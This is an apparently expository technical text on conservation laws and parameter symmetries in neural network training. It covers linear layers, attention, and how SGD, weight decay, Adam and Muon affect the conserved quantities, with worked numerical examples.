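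### The matrix law for linear layers

When no activation function stands between two matrices, the laws for single neurons become part of a larger one. Let the network compute W₂W₁x, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product W₂W₁. Gradient flow then moves the two matrices according to

dW₁/dt = −W₂ᵀG
dW₂/dt = −GW₁ᵀ

The product rule gives the same result for W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂, namely −W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ − W₁GᵀW₂. Their difference

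W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂

therefore stays constant in every entry. The diagonal entries are the familiar differences of squared norms, one for each hidden unit. The others involve pairs of units: the inner product of their incoming weights minus the inner product of their outgoing weights.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found an earlier, simpler form of the law in linear networks with standardised, uncorrelated inputs. For certain starting weights, such a network splits into independent parts, each linking one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs. Each part has two strengths, a and b, which follow the equations of the smallest network, and a² − b² stays constant. In deeper networks, the difference between the squares of any two layers' strengths also stays constant.

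Du and colleagues credit Arora and colleagues (2018) with the matrix law for fully linear networks. Their own proof needs only two consecutive layers with nothing nonlinear between them, so the rest of the network can be nonlinear. Nguyen and Montúfar give LoRA as a current example, a fine-tuning method that keeps a large weight matrix fixed and adds to it the product of two smaller trainable matrices. The network's output depends on the two small matrices only through their product, so they obey the law whatever the rest of the network does with that product.

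With h hidden units, W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ is a symmetric h × h matrix, so it has at most h(h + 1)/2 distinct entries. Marcotte and colleagues proved in 2023 that these entries account for every conserved quantity of a two-layer linear network, provided that stacking the two layers' weights gives a full-rank matrix. The entries are not always independent. For example, a network with one input, ten linear hidden units and one output has only 20 weights, but the matrix has 55 distinct entries. By Marcotte and colleagues' formula, 19 of these are independent, which leaves the weights one degree of freedom to move in.

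### How the comparison with Noether's theorem breaks down

Saxe and colleagues attribute their conserved quantity to Noether's theorem, and Kunin and colleagues describe their results as similar to it. The theorem, which Emmy Noether published in 1918, applies to physical systems whose motion follows from a function called the Lagrangian, which in simple cases is kinetic energy minus potential energy. Every continuous symmetry of the Lagrangian gives a conserved quantity. For example, if shifting a particle sideways changes neither its kinetic nor its potential energy, its sideways momentum is constant.

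Nguyen and Montúfar point out that gradient flow does not come from a Lagrangian, so Noether's theorem does not apply directly. A particle with inertia can keep moving at a constant speed along a symmetry direction, but gradient flow has no inertia, and its velocity in that direction is always zero. This restricts the velocity of the weights, but it does not guarantee that any function of their position stays constant.

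A car's wheels, for example, prevent it from sliding sideways, but the driver can still move it into a parking space alongside by steering while driving forwards and backwards. No function of the car's position and heading stays constant, even though its sideways velocity is always zero. In training, changing the dataset plays the role of steering. A conserved quantity must stay constant for every dataset and every starting point, so it must also stay constant when the data changes partway through training. Alternating between datasets can sometimes move the weights along a direction that is forbidden at each moment, and no conserved quantity can then rule out movement in that direction.

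Nguyen and Montúfar show the difference in a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. It has eight weights in two 2 × 2 matrices. Replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ preserves the function for every invertible A, which gives four independent ways to move:

- scale the first hidden unit
- scale the second hidden unit
- stretch the hidden plane along one diagonal and shrink it along the other
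- rotate the hidden plane

The first two give the conserved differences for the two units, and the diagonal stretch gives the off-diagonal entry of W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂. The rotation gives no conserved quantity. There is no fourth conserved quantity, because the matrix law is complete for this network.

### When does a symmetry give a law?

A symmetry's direction field gives the direction in which the symmetry moves each weight setting. According to Nguyen and Montúfar's criterion, the symmetry gives a conservation law when this field is the gradient of some function h, so that it points in the direction in which h increases fastest. The conserved quantity is then h, because its gradient is a symmetry direction and is therefore perpendicular to the loss gradient.

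A symmetry's field is the gradient of some function h exactly when, for every pair of weights, differentiating each weight's component of the field with respect to the other weight gives the same result. The rescaling field (w₁, −w₂) passes this test because both derivatives are zero, and its function is h = ½(w₁² − w₂²). A rotation of two weights has the field (−w₂, w₁), whose derivatives are −1 and 1, so it fails. The rotation field's arrows run in circles, so if it were a gradient, h would increase all the way around a circle and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

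Most of the symmetries considered here act linearly, so their direction field is Mθ for some fixed matrix M. If M is symmetric, it stretches or shrinks the weights along perpendicular axes, and ½θᵀMθ is conserved. Kunin and colleagues' general theorem gives the conserved quantity as the inner product of the weights with the direction field, θᵀMθ. A rotation has an antisymmetric M, which makes this inner product zero for all weights, so the theorem still holds but does not constrain training.

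Their theorem also has an extra condition, which excludes some symmetries that do give laws. Nguyen and Montúfar's example is the network

f(x) = w₁ · exp(2w₂) · x

Adding g to w₂ and multiplying w₁ by exp(−2g) leaves the function unchanged. The direction field of this symmetry, (−2w₁, 1), is the gradient of w₂ − w₁², so w₂ − w₁² is conserved even though the symmetry does not meet the extra condition.

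A symmetry can give a conservation law even when its field fails the test. For example, rotating the two weights in f(x) = (w₁² + w₂²) · x preserves the function, and the rotation field fails the test as before. But the loss gradient always points towards or away from the origin, so the angle of the weight vector stays constant. The gradient of this angle is (−w₂, w₁) / (w₁² + w₂²), which is the rotation field divided by the squared distance from the origin. To count the laws, we therefore have to consider every combination of the symmetry fields, including those whose coefficients depend on the weights.

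### The size of the gap

Nguyen and Montúfar's main theorem does this count. Suppose a network has N weights. Let r be the number of independent directions that loss gradients can take at a weight setting, over all possible training examples. Let s be the number after adding every direction that alternating between datasets can produce. Mathematicians find these extra directions with the Lie bracket, which measures the leftover movement after following one field, then another, then the first backwards and the second backwards. If r and s are constant near the setting, then

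independent symmetries = N − r
independent conserved quantities = N − s
gap = s − r

The symmetries here are continuous and preserve the loss for every dataset. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when alternating between datasets adds no new directions. Marcotte and colleagues proved an earlier version of the formula for conserved quantities.

In the 2 × 2 linear network, N is 8. The loss gradient depends on the four entries of the product W₂W₁, so r is 4 and there are four symmetries. Alternating between datasets adds the rotation, which raises s to 5 and leaves three conserved quantities. More generally, if both matrices of a two-layer linear network with h hidden units have rank h, the network has h² symmetry directions and h(h + 1)/2 conserved quantities. The difference, h(h − 1)/2, is the number of independent rotations in h dimensions.

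Two-layer ReLU networks have as many independent conserved quantities as rescaling symmetries. Marcotte and colleagues proved that, without biases, these networks have exactly one independent conservation law for each hidden neuron, provided that the neurons switch on and off along different boundaries and have nonzero incoming and outgoing weights. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged, but rotations that mix neurons generally change the output because ReLU acts on each neuron separately.

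The survey by Zhao and colleagues listed as an open question whether every conserved quantity comes from a known symmetry. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that each one comes from some symmetry, though not necessarily a known one. If h is conserved, moving the weights along the gradient of h leaves the loss unchanged for every dataset. This movement may be possible only over a limited distance, so they call it a partial symmetry. For losses that distinguish between different outputs, the movement also preserves the function the network computes.

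Together with Sussmann's theorem, this implies that tanh networks with one hidden layer and no unnecessary neurons have no conserved quantities under gradient flow, except constant functions of the weights. This is because their only symmetries are discrete. Such a network still has equivalent weight settings, but no conservation law can be used to predict which of them a training run will reach.

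When there is a gap, the conserved quantities do not fully determine the endpoint. Suppose the 2 × 2 linear network learns to copy its input and starts with all three conserved quantities at zero. If training reaches zero loss, W₁ must be a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and W₂ must be its inverse. The conserved quantities are zero for every rotation angle, so they do not determine the angle. In one solution, each hidden unit carries one of the inputs. In another, rotated by 45 degrees from the first, each hidden unit carries an equal mixture of both, up to sign. The full set of starting weights and the data determine which solution a run reaches.

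Other starting values leave a similar one-dimensional family of solutions. Nguyen and Montúfar show that, for this kind of task, the conservation laws do fix the singular values of both final matrices, which describe how strongly each matrix stretches its inputs. In the smallest network, the conserved quantity and the signs of the weights together determine the endpoint completely.

### Attention

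An attention head contains two linear pairs, so the matrix law applies to each of them. For a head without biases, gradient flow conserves

W_QW_Qᵀ − W_KW_Kᵀ
W_VW_Vᵀ − W_OᵀW_O

Marcotte and colleagues (2025) prove that a single-head layer has no conservation laws beyond these, provided that the weights meet certain rank conditions. Query, key and value biases transform like an extra column of their matrices, so they add terms to the same formulas.

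For layers with several heads, Marcotte and colleagues showed that each head obeys the same laws but left open whether there are others. Tran, Bui and colleagues offered a proof that there are no others (*Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures*, 2026). Nguyen and Montúfar found that this proof was missing a step and gave their own, which also covers grouped-query attention. They assume that the matrices have full rank and that no two heads have the same query–key product.

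In grouped-query attention, several query heads share a key matrix and a value matrix, so each conservation law applies to the whole group instead of a single head. Within each group, gradient flow conserves the sum of W_QW_Qᵀ over the query heads, minus W_KW_Kᵀ for the shared key matrix. It also conserves W_VW_Vᵀ for the shared value matrix, minus the sum of W_OᵀW_O over the heads. A change in one head can therefore offset a change in another.

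For one query–key pair with head dimension D = 64, the counts are

symmetry directions: 64² = 4,096
conserved quantities: 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080
gap: 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016

Across GPT-2 small's attention weights, the 599,040 redundant stretches correspond to as many conserved quantities, and the 580,608 rotations correspond to none.

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) removes most of the query–key symmetries, so fewer query–key laws remain. The completeness proof does not cover RoPE, but the basic derivation still applies to the remaining symmetries. We can scale each pair of query coordinates up and the matching key coordinates down, which gives one conserved difference per pair. In Llama 2 70B, where D = 128, each group therefore has 64 query–key laws. RoPE does not affect the value–output side, which has 128 × 129 / 2 = 8,256 laws per group.

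### Whole networks

These laws for single layers carry over to a complete transformer. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that a network inherits all of a component's laws if it depends on the component's weights only through the function that the component computes. The rest of the network can change the gradient that reaches the component, but cannot make that gradient point along one of the component's symmetry directions.

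Adding a block's output to the residual stream doesn't change the block's conservation laws. A block that computes g(x) and one that computes x + g(x) have the same derivatives with respect to their weights, because x does not depend on those weights. Marcotte and colleagues use this in a 2025 paper on deep residual networks with ReLU blocks, and transformers with single-head attention and no normalisation. They prove that the laws involving only one block's weights are exactly the laws of that block on its own.

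Marcotte and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no conservation law connects two neighbouring blocks in the residual ReLU networks they study. This holds even though no activation function separates the matrix that writes to the residual stream from the next block's reading matrix. The next block reads the whole stream, not only what the previous block wrote, so rescaling those two matrices alone would change how it reads everything else.

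A conservation law for the residual stream has to include every matrix that writes to it or reads from it. Without normalisation, we could stretch the stream as well as rotate it. The stretches would give a conserved quantity equal to the sum of WWᵀ over all the matrices that write to the stream, including the embedding, minus the sum of WᵀW over all those that read from it. Normalisation leaves only the rotations, which don't give a conserved quantity in this way.

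In special cases, a network can have more conservation laws than its blocks have separately. Marcotte and colleagues describe a network with two residual ReLU blocks, one input and one output. Each block has two weights and one conserved difference, which gives two laws. But if the incoming weights of both blocks and the outgoing weight of the first have the same sign, there are three laws. In that region, the loss gradient always points along a single line in the four-dimensional weight space, whatever the data, which leaves three dimensions that each correspond to a law. They also checked two-block networks with wider inputs numerically and found no additional laws.

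The complete list of conservation laws is known for few deep networks. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that networks with power activations have exactly one law per hidden neuron, provided that only finitely many parameter settings compute the same function, apart from permutations and rescalings. They know of no earlier complete list for any deep architecture.

Deep linear networks are harder to analyse, even though their function is only a product of matrices. Each neighbouring pair of layers obeys the matrix law, but in 2023 Marcotte and colleagues left open whether networks with more than two layers have other conserved quantities. They found none in computer calculations on small deep linear and ReLU networks.

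Nguyen and Montúfar's method for combining the laws of separate components does not solve this problem. It works only if the function of the whole network determines the function of each component, and a product of matrices does not determine its factors. They therefore give only an upper bound of (L − 1)D² independent laws for L square layers of width D whose product has full rank. Three layers of width 10 have 300 weights and 110 known laws, and the bound is 200.

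## Do the conserved quantities survive real training?

Real training, unlike gradient flow, takes finite steps, estimates gradients from small batches of examples, and usually adds weight decay, momentum or a separate step size for every weight. Under plain gradient descent, the conserved quantities drift slowly, and weight decay shrinks them at a known rate. Adam, the optimizer used to train most large language models, fails to conserve most of them even when its steps are tiny.

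### Finite steps

Suppose a rescaling symmetry links incoming weights w and outgoing weights v, and let C = |w|² − |v|² be the difference that gradient flow keeps constant. If the gradients for the two sets of weights are g₁ and g₂, one step of size η changes C by

−2η(w·g₁ − v·g₂) + η²(|g₁|² − |g₂|²)

The symmetry makes the first bracket zero, so C is constant under gradient flow. The second term remains whenever the step is finite.

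In the smallest network, with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the gradient at (2, 1) is (1, 2). A step with η = 0.1 moves the weights to (1.9, 0.8), and the difference w₁² − w₂² falls from 3 to 3.61 − 0.64 = 2.97. The formula gives the same change, 0.01 × (1 − 4) = −0.03.

The larger weight in this network always has the smaller gradient, so each step brings the squared weights slightly closer together unless η is very large. By the end of training, the difference between the squares is about 2.96 and the weights are (1.807, 0.553), close to the gradient-flow endpoint of (1.817, 0.550). In wider networks, the difference can grow or shrink. Halving η divides the change per step by about four but doubles the number of steps needed, so the total drift roughly halves.

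Finite steps affect the other laws differently. In the matrix that feeds a softmax, the gradients in each column add up to exactly zero, so a step of any size leaves the column's sum unchanged. With batch normalisation, the gradient g is perpendicular to a neuron's incoming weight vector w. By Pythagoras' theorem, each step with learning rate η therefore increases the vector's squared length from |w|² to |w|² + η²|g|².

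### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In continuous time it adds −λθ to the velocity of the weights, where λ sets its strength. Without the finite-step term, the difference then follows

C(t) = exp(−2λt) · C(0)

where t is the number of steps multiplied by η. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, for example, C halves about every 35,000 steps.

Marcotte and colleagues prove that every conserved quantity under weight decay of strength λ comes from a quantity C that is conserved without it. If we multiply the weights at time t by exp(λt) and compute C from the result, it stays constant. The starting value of C therefore still determines C for the actual weights at every later time, but its influence fades.

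The limit, C = 0, is also the point on the orbit with the smallest weights. For example, among positive pairs with w₁w₂ = 1, w₁² + w₂² is smallest at (1, 1). For a pair of linear layers, weight decay drives the whole matrix W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ towards zero. Rotating the hidden units doesn't change the weight decay penalty, because it leaves the norms of both matrices unchanged.

### The test on VGG-16

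Kunin and colleagues combined both effects in a modified gradient flow that follows the path of gradient descent more closely. To a good approximation, gradient descent with step size η follows the gradient flow of L + (η/4)|∇L|² instead of L. With weight decay included, the difference becomes

C(t) = exp(−2λt) · C(0) + η ∫₀ᵗ exp(−2λ(t − s)) · (|g₁(s)|² − |g₂(s)|²) ds

The first term is the fading influence of the starting weights. The integral adds up the finite-step changes, counting recent ones more heavily. The squared length of a batch-normalised weight vector follows the same formula with |g|² in place of the difference. The formula for a softmax column's sum has no integral term, so the sum shrinks as exp(−λt).

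They tested these formulas on VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, trained on the Tiny ImageNet collection of small photographs. Training used a step size of 0.1, batches of 256 images and 100 passes through the data, with several strengths of weight decay. The team tracked three kinds of quantity:

- the column sums of the final layer
- the squared weight norms of channels with batch normalisation (a channel is a convolutional network's counterpart of a neuron)
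- the differences in squared norm between the fourth and fifth convolutional layers

The predicted curves almost exactly matched the measured ones. Without weight decay, the batch-normalised norms only grew. With strong weight decay, the differences between layers fell exponentially to zero.

Only the column sums were predicted from the starting weights alone. The other two predictions needed gradient norms from the training run. They confirm that finite steps and weight decay account for the drift, but they could not have been used before training to predict the final weights.

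Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones. Each recent gradient was perpendicular to the symmetry direction at the weights where it was computed, but that direction has since turned slightly, so the average is not exactly perpendicular to the current one. Kunin and colleagues show that the formerly conserved quantities then behave like a spring with friction, driven by the gradient norms. At the common momentum setting of 0.9, friction dominates, and the quantities' curves look like those without momentum, but on a different time scale. At 0.99, the column sums in VGG-16 oscillated, as the equations predicted.

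### Minibatch noise

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each gradient from a minibatch, a small random sample of the training examples. The estimates are noisy, but each is perpendicular to the symmetry direction, because a symmetry of the function preserves the loss on every example. Noise therefore affects C only through the squared gradients in the η² term.

Under Marcotte and colleagues' bound, k steps of constant size η change C by at most η²kG on average if the expected squared length of the minibatch gradient never exceeds G. This limit grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the step size at step k is instead proportional to 1/k, the average total change stays bounded however long training lasts.

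To check this, Marcotte and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a residual image classifier, on CIFAR-10 images using SGD without momentum or weight decay. They tried step sizes η from 0.001 to 0.005, with ten runs of 50 steps at each. The relative change in the conserved difference for the first residual block grew in proportion to η², as predicted. The change in the conserved query–key quantity for one head of a transformer trained on film reviews scaled the same way. However, 50 steps is a very short run, and small errors at each step can add up over a longer one.

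Nguyen and Montúfar tracked the conserved quantities for much longer, in a small language model that predicts Shakespeare's text one character at a time. The model had six layers with six attention heads each, and two of the layers used grouped-query attention. They trained it for 20,000 SGD updates with a constant step size of 0.01 and no weight decay, dropout or gradient clipping. By the end, the model wrote recognisable words in the form of a play.

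Small steps make everything in a network change slowly, so slow drift alone is weak evidence for a conservation law. Nguyen and Montúfar compared the conserved difference W_QW_Qᵀ − W_KW_Kᵀ with the sum of the same two matrices, which no conservation law covers. They divided both changes by the initial size of the matrices. The query–key differences drifted much less than the sums throughout training. The value–output differences also drifted much less than their sums in most layers, but in layers 1 and 2 (counting from 0) this held only for the first 5,000 updates. Grouped queries can't fully explain this exception, since layer 1 used them and layer 2 did not.

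### The noise equilibrium

The drift from noise has a preferred direction. Near the end of training the average gradient is close to zero, but the gradients of single examples still vary. Let N₁ and N₂ be the total variances of the single-example gradients for the incoming and outgoing weights, and let B be the batch size. With weight decay included, C then changes on average at the rate

dC/dt = −2λC + (η/B)(N₁ − N₂)

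Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones leaves the function unchanged, but it halves the incoming gradients and doubles the outgoing ones. N₁ therefore falls to a quarter of its value and N₂ quadruples. Noise now makes the outgoing weights grow faster than the incoming ones, which undoes the imbalance.

*Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. For each rescaling-type symmetry, the orbit through any weight setting has a single point where the drift stops, except in special cases such as when the noise vanishes. The drift moves the weights towards this point, which the paper calls the noise equilibrium. The equilibrium may lie at infinity. For example, batch-normalised weights trained without weight decay keep growing and never settle at a finite length. *Noise Balance and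 Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) had earlier derived the result for ordinary rescaling.

In the smallest network, both gradients contain the same random factor, multiplied by w₂ in one case and w₁ in the other. If that factor has variance V, then N₁ − N₂ = −V(w₁² − w₂²), and without weight decay

dC/dt = −(ηV/B) · C

Noise therefore shrinks the difference exponentially, much as weight decay does, but without pulling the product w₁w₂ towards zero. With V = 1, η = 0.1 and B = 1, the difference falls by about 1% per step. With batches of 100 examples, the same decline takes 100 times as many steps.

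In wider networks, equal noise does not generally mean equal norms. For a two-layer linear network that has learned its target apart from random noise in the labels, Ziyin and colleagues find that the equilibrium satisfies

W₁S_xW₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀS_εW₂

Here S_x describes how the inputs vary in different directions and S_ε does the same for the label noise, each scaled so that its diagonal entries sum to 1. With 100 inputs, 10 outputs and equal variation in every direction, the squared norm of W₁ ends up ten times that of W₂, whereas weight decay would make them equal. The noise equilibrium isn't always the flattest point on the orbit, because SGD can move towards a flatter or a sharper solution, depending on the data.

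Experiments agree with the theory in small networks. In two-layer linear networks started from the same weights, SGD ended close to the predicted equilibrium, while gradient descent on the full data ended more than an order of magnitude away. In a deep linear network trained on handwritten digits, the middle layers reached the same norm whether they started with equal or different norms.

Ziyin and colleagues also trained a two-layer tanh network to reproduce 40-dimensional inputs from noisy targets. Its hidden representation came close to the linear formula under SGD but not under full gradient descent. This network has no exact continuous symmetry, but a tanh neuron is nearly linear when its input is small, so the result suggests that an approximate symmetry may be enough.

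How close the weights get to equilibrium depends on the step size η, the batch size B and the length of training. With large steps and small batches, the weights can approach equilibrium early. With little noise, most of the movement along the orbit comes after the loss has fallen. If the network fits every example exactly, the noise disappears and the drift stops, even if the weights haven't reached equilibrium. Ziyin and colleagues consider this case irrelevant to large language models, which have far too much training text to fit exactly.

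The result also depends on training in finite steps. In theory, full-batch gradient descent has a similar resting point, because its squared gradients enter the same η² term, but according to the paper, models reach it much more easily with SGD. The theorem covers symmetries that stretch and shrink the weights, but not rotations.

### Adam and AdamW

Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so weights with small gradients take steps of about the same size as weights with large ones. AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks all the weights in a separate step.

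The separate scaling breaks the derivation at its first step. If Adam divides the two gradients in the smallest network by s₁ and s₂, the leading change in w₁² − w₂² is

−2η(w₁g₁/s₁ − w₂g₂/s₂)

The symmetry guarantees that w₁g₁ = w₂g₂, but the two terms cancel only if s₁ = s₂ or both products are zero. Otherwise, the conserved quantity changes at each step by an amount proportional to η, not η². Using smaller steps leaves the total drift about the same, because training for the same time takes proportionally more of them.

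The simplest case is sign descent, in which each weight moves by η in the direction that lowers the loss. Adam's first step has this form if we ignore the small constant in its denominator. From (2, 1), a step with η = 0.1 leads to (1.9, 0.9), and w₁² − w₂² falls from 3 to 2.8. Both weights keep shrinking by the same amount, so w₁ − w₂ stays at 1 until their product reaches 1.

| Training from (2, 1) to w₁w₂ = 1 | Final weights | Final w₁² − w₂² |
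|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | (1.817, 0.550) | 3 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.1 | (1.807, 0.553) | 2.96 |
| Sign descent, very small steps | (1.618, 0.618) | 2.24 |

Here, sign descent conserves |w₁| − |w₂| instead of the original quantity. Larger networks seem to have no such replacement. Marcotte and colleagues searched by computer for quantities that sign descent, a simplified Adam, conserves in two-layer linear networks and attention layers. They found none except when each layer has a single weight. The search was numerical, so it doesn't prove that no others exist, and it left out Adam's running averages.

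The softmax law also fails under Adam. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, trained a softmax classifier with 512 classes for 300 steps under twelve optimizers and measured how far the average of its output weight vectors moved. Under SGD, with or without momentum, it moved by less than 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. Under Adam it moved by 0.66. The gradients in each column still sum to zero, but Adam rescales each one separately, so the rescaled values no longer sum to zero. For a token that has not appeared recently, Adam's average of squared gradients is small, so Adam magnifies the many small updates that lower the token's score. Shifting all the output vectors by the same amount does not change the predictions if the output matrix is separate from the embedding and has no weight decay.

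*Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) compares AdamW with a modified Adam that handles movement along the symmetry orbit separately. In a small transformer, the modified version kept that movement orders of magnitude smaller than AdamW did.

AdamW's weight decay still pulls the difference of squared norms towards zero, but the Adam part of the update can push it away again. A rough calculation suggests where the two might balance. Suppose Adam's scaled steps behave like independent random steps of size η. Each squared weight then gains about η² per step and loses about 2ηλw² to weight decay, so it settles near

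w² = η/(2λ)

This value is the same for every weight, so two matrices linked by a symmetry would have equal average squared entries. Their norms would be equal only if they had the same number of entries. Real gradients also have a consistent direction, so this is at most a tendency.

An experiment in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) suggests that training can take a long time to correct an imbalance. Kim took a partly trained transformer with 123.8 million parameters and rescaled pairs of matrices in opposite directions. The edit barely changed the loss when training resumed, but by the end of training the model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts text, was 3.78 higher than an unedited copy's. Periodically restoring equal norms within each pair brought the perplexity to within 0.02 of the unedited copy's. Without the edit, the same rebalancing made almost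 no difference to perplexity, so ordinary training had not produced a harmful imbalance, though the weights may not have been exactly balanced.

### Muon

For each weight matrix, Muon averages the gradients and sets all nonzero singular values of the result to 1, which makes the update equally strong in every direction the averaged gradients span. For a single weight, this leaves only the gradient's sign, so the sign-descent row of the table also describes Muon without momentum. Muon therefore breaks the rescaling law in the smallest network. That network is also the simplest case of the matrix law for linear layers, so Muon breaks that law too.

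Muon preserves the softmax sums. Kar proves this for any step size, and in the classifier experiment the average moved by less than 10⁻¹⁶. In practice, though, Muon usually trains only the hidden layers and AdamW trains the output layer, so the sums can drift.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves that Muon also respects rotations of a linear pair, so two runs that start from rotated copies of the same weights remain rotated copies. Adam does not respect these rotations, so the choice of coordinate axes can affect which function it learns. Respecting a symmetry in this sense is different from having a conserved quantity. Gradient flow on the smallest network conserves w₁² − w₂², but it does not respect the rescaling symmetry, because two rescaled copies of the network learn at different speeds.

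### Which equivalent weights does training favour?

The best-supported conclusion is that SGD with weight decay balances the weights, with a shift towards equal gradient noise when the noise is strong. The exponential decay of the starting difference is a mathematical result, and the VGG-16 experiment confirms it in a full-sized network. The difference falls to about a third of its starting value only after 1/(2ηλ) steps, so balancing requires a long enough run. Without weight decay, the difference stays near its starting value in a short run with small steps and moves towards the noise equilibrium in a long one. The evidence for reaching that equilibrium comes mainly from linear and two-layer networks.

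The answer is much less certain for AdamW and Muon. With a learning rate of η = 0.0003 and weight decay of λ = 0.1, weight decay alone would reduce a starting difference to about 0.25% of its value in 100,000 steps. The starting difference is therefore a poor guide to a large model's final weights, but those weights are not necessarily balanced, because the optimizer keeps creating new differences. No result here shows which point on the orbit these optimizers tend to reach in a full transformer.

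Weight decay and the noise theorem, like the conservation laws, do not determine the rotations. Two trained attention heads can therefore both be perfectly balanced and compute the same function while their query and key coordinates are rotated relative to each other.

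## Do the conserved quantities say anything about what a model has learned?

A conserved quantity keeps its starting value whatever the training data, so measuring one in a finished model can reveal something about the starting weights but nothing about the data. The starting value can still affect which function a network learns, how fast it learns and which features form during training.

### The sceptical case

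Some interpretability researchers regard the conserved quantities as little more than coordinates along flat directions of the loss. In the smallest network, w₁² − w₂² labels the points of minimum loss, but the network computes f(x) = x at all of them, so the label cannot distinguish between behaviours.

Conserved quantities in physics are more informative than those in network training. A pendulum's energy determines how high it swings, but two networks with different values of w₁² − w₂² can give the same output for every input. On this view, a network's conserved quantities help with calculations about training but offer little insight into the model's internals.

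*Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* supports part of this description, since it uses the quantities as coordinates along the set of best solutions. It also shows that a common random initialization method confines them to a narrow range. In a two-layer linear network with 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, the squared norm of the incoming weights exceeds that of the outgoing weights by 90 on average, and individual initializations fall close to that value. The total imbalance between the two therefore explains little of why two runs initialized this way differ.

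One reply to the sceptics concerns symmetries that appear only during training, such as those of dead neurons. Another such symmetry can appear in a ReLU network with one input, whose graph is a line with kinks. If the slopes on the two sides of a kink become equal, the kink disappears, and the point where it was can move without changing the function.

These symmetries depend on what the network has learned, and their conserved quantities can too. For example, while several ReLU neurons are active on every training example, they obey the matrix law for linear layers. The off-diagonal entries of that matrix could change earlier in training, so the values at which they become constant depend on the data. The sceptics expect these quantities to be no more interesting than the ordinary ones. It is an open question whether they reveal anything about a model's computation.

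In a badly unbalanced network, the weights on one side of a neuron learn much faster than those on the other. One practitioner reports that choosing the set of equivalent weights with the smallest total gradient sped up learning and made it possible to train networks of more than 100 layers without residual connections. Normalisation seems to give modern networks much the same benefit. Rotating each layer leaves the random distribution of starting weights unchanged, and a more speculative suggestion is to study how training breaks that symmetry.

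### Equivalent starting weights can learn different functions

The sceptical argument compares networks that have finished training. Comparing them at the start gives a different result. Take a network with two inputs, one hidden neuron and no activation function:

f(x) = a · (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

Gradient flow conserves C = w₁² + w₂² − a². Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 0) with target 1, and the network starts by computing f(x) = x₂. Many choices of weights give this function, including a = 2 with w = (0, 0.5) and a = 0.5 with w = (0, 2).

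The example has x₂ = 0, so w₂ receives no gradient and stays fixed. The other two weights change until aw₁ = 1. Since C and w₂ are constant, so is a² − w₁². For the start with a = 2, this gives

a² = (4 + √(4² + 4)) / 2 ≈ 4.236

so a ends near 2.06, and the final coefficient of x₂ is 2.06 × 0.5 ≈ 1.03.

| Starting a | Starting w | C | Learned function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0, 0.5) | −3.75 | x₁ + 1.03x₂ |
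| 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | x₁ + 1.27x₂ |
| 0.5 | (0, 2) | 3.75 | x₁ + 2.13x₂ |

All three networks fit the training example perfectly, but on the input (0, 1) they output 1.03, 1.27 and 2.13. They started with equivalent weights but learned different functions from the same data. The coefficient of x₂ grows only because a grows, and a smaller initial a must grow by a larger factor before the network fits the example.

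*Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result for this type of network. When many functions fit the data, gradient flow reaches one that balances being small against pointing in the same direction as the starting function. C determines that balance. Large incoming weights shift it towards the starting direction, which is why the last network in the table keeps so much of x₂.

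This also changes the comparison with physics, because the motion that C constrains is training. A pendulum's energy distinguishes between its possible motions, and networks with different values of C can likewise train differently, even if they start with the same function. When the data allow only one solution, as in the smallest network, these networks also end with the same function, and C affects only the path of training and the final weights.

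### Lazy and rich training

C also helps determine whether a network forms new features. At one extreme, called lazy training, the network behaves almost like a linear model built on its initial features, and its hidden activations usually change little. At the other extreme, called rich training, the network forms new features suited to the task.

The usual way to tell them apart is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small gradient step on one input x′ changes the output for another input x. For the network above it is

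K(x, x′) = a²(x · x′) + (w · x)(w · x′)

The first term comes from changes to w and the second from changes to a. The kernel stays nearly constant in lazy training and changes substantially in rich training.

Kunin and colleagues solve this network exactly for inputs that are uncorrelated and equally variable. Let s = a|w| be the size of the function, with a positive, and let φ be the cosine of the angle between w and the target direction. If the target function has size 1, their equations become

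ds/dt = (a² + |w|²) · (φ − s)
dφ/dt = (a/|w|) · (1 − φ²)

The ratio a/|w| therefore sets how fast the neuron turns towards the target, and a² + |w|² sets how fast the function's size changes. The table compares three initializations that compute the same function, of size 0.1.

| Starting a | Starting \|w\| | Turning speed a/\|w\| | Size speed a² + \|w\|² | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 100 | lazy |
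| 0.316 | 0.316 | 1 | 0.2 | rich |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.001 | 100 | lazy, then rich |

With a large outgoing weight, w turns to the target almost at once, and the function then grows quickly to the right size. The kernel barely changes, because a² dominates it and a stays close to 10. In the balanced network, w turns while the function is still small. The function then grows, and the kernel changes in both size and direction. With large incoming weights, the function first reaches the best size for its starting direction, and w turns slowly afterward.

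In the first row, the hidden neuron ends up pointing in a completely different direction, but it contributes too little to the kernel for the kernel to change visibly. A constant kernel therefore does not guarantee constant features, so interpretability researchers have reason to check the features directly instead of relying on the kernel.

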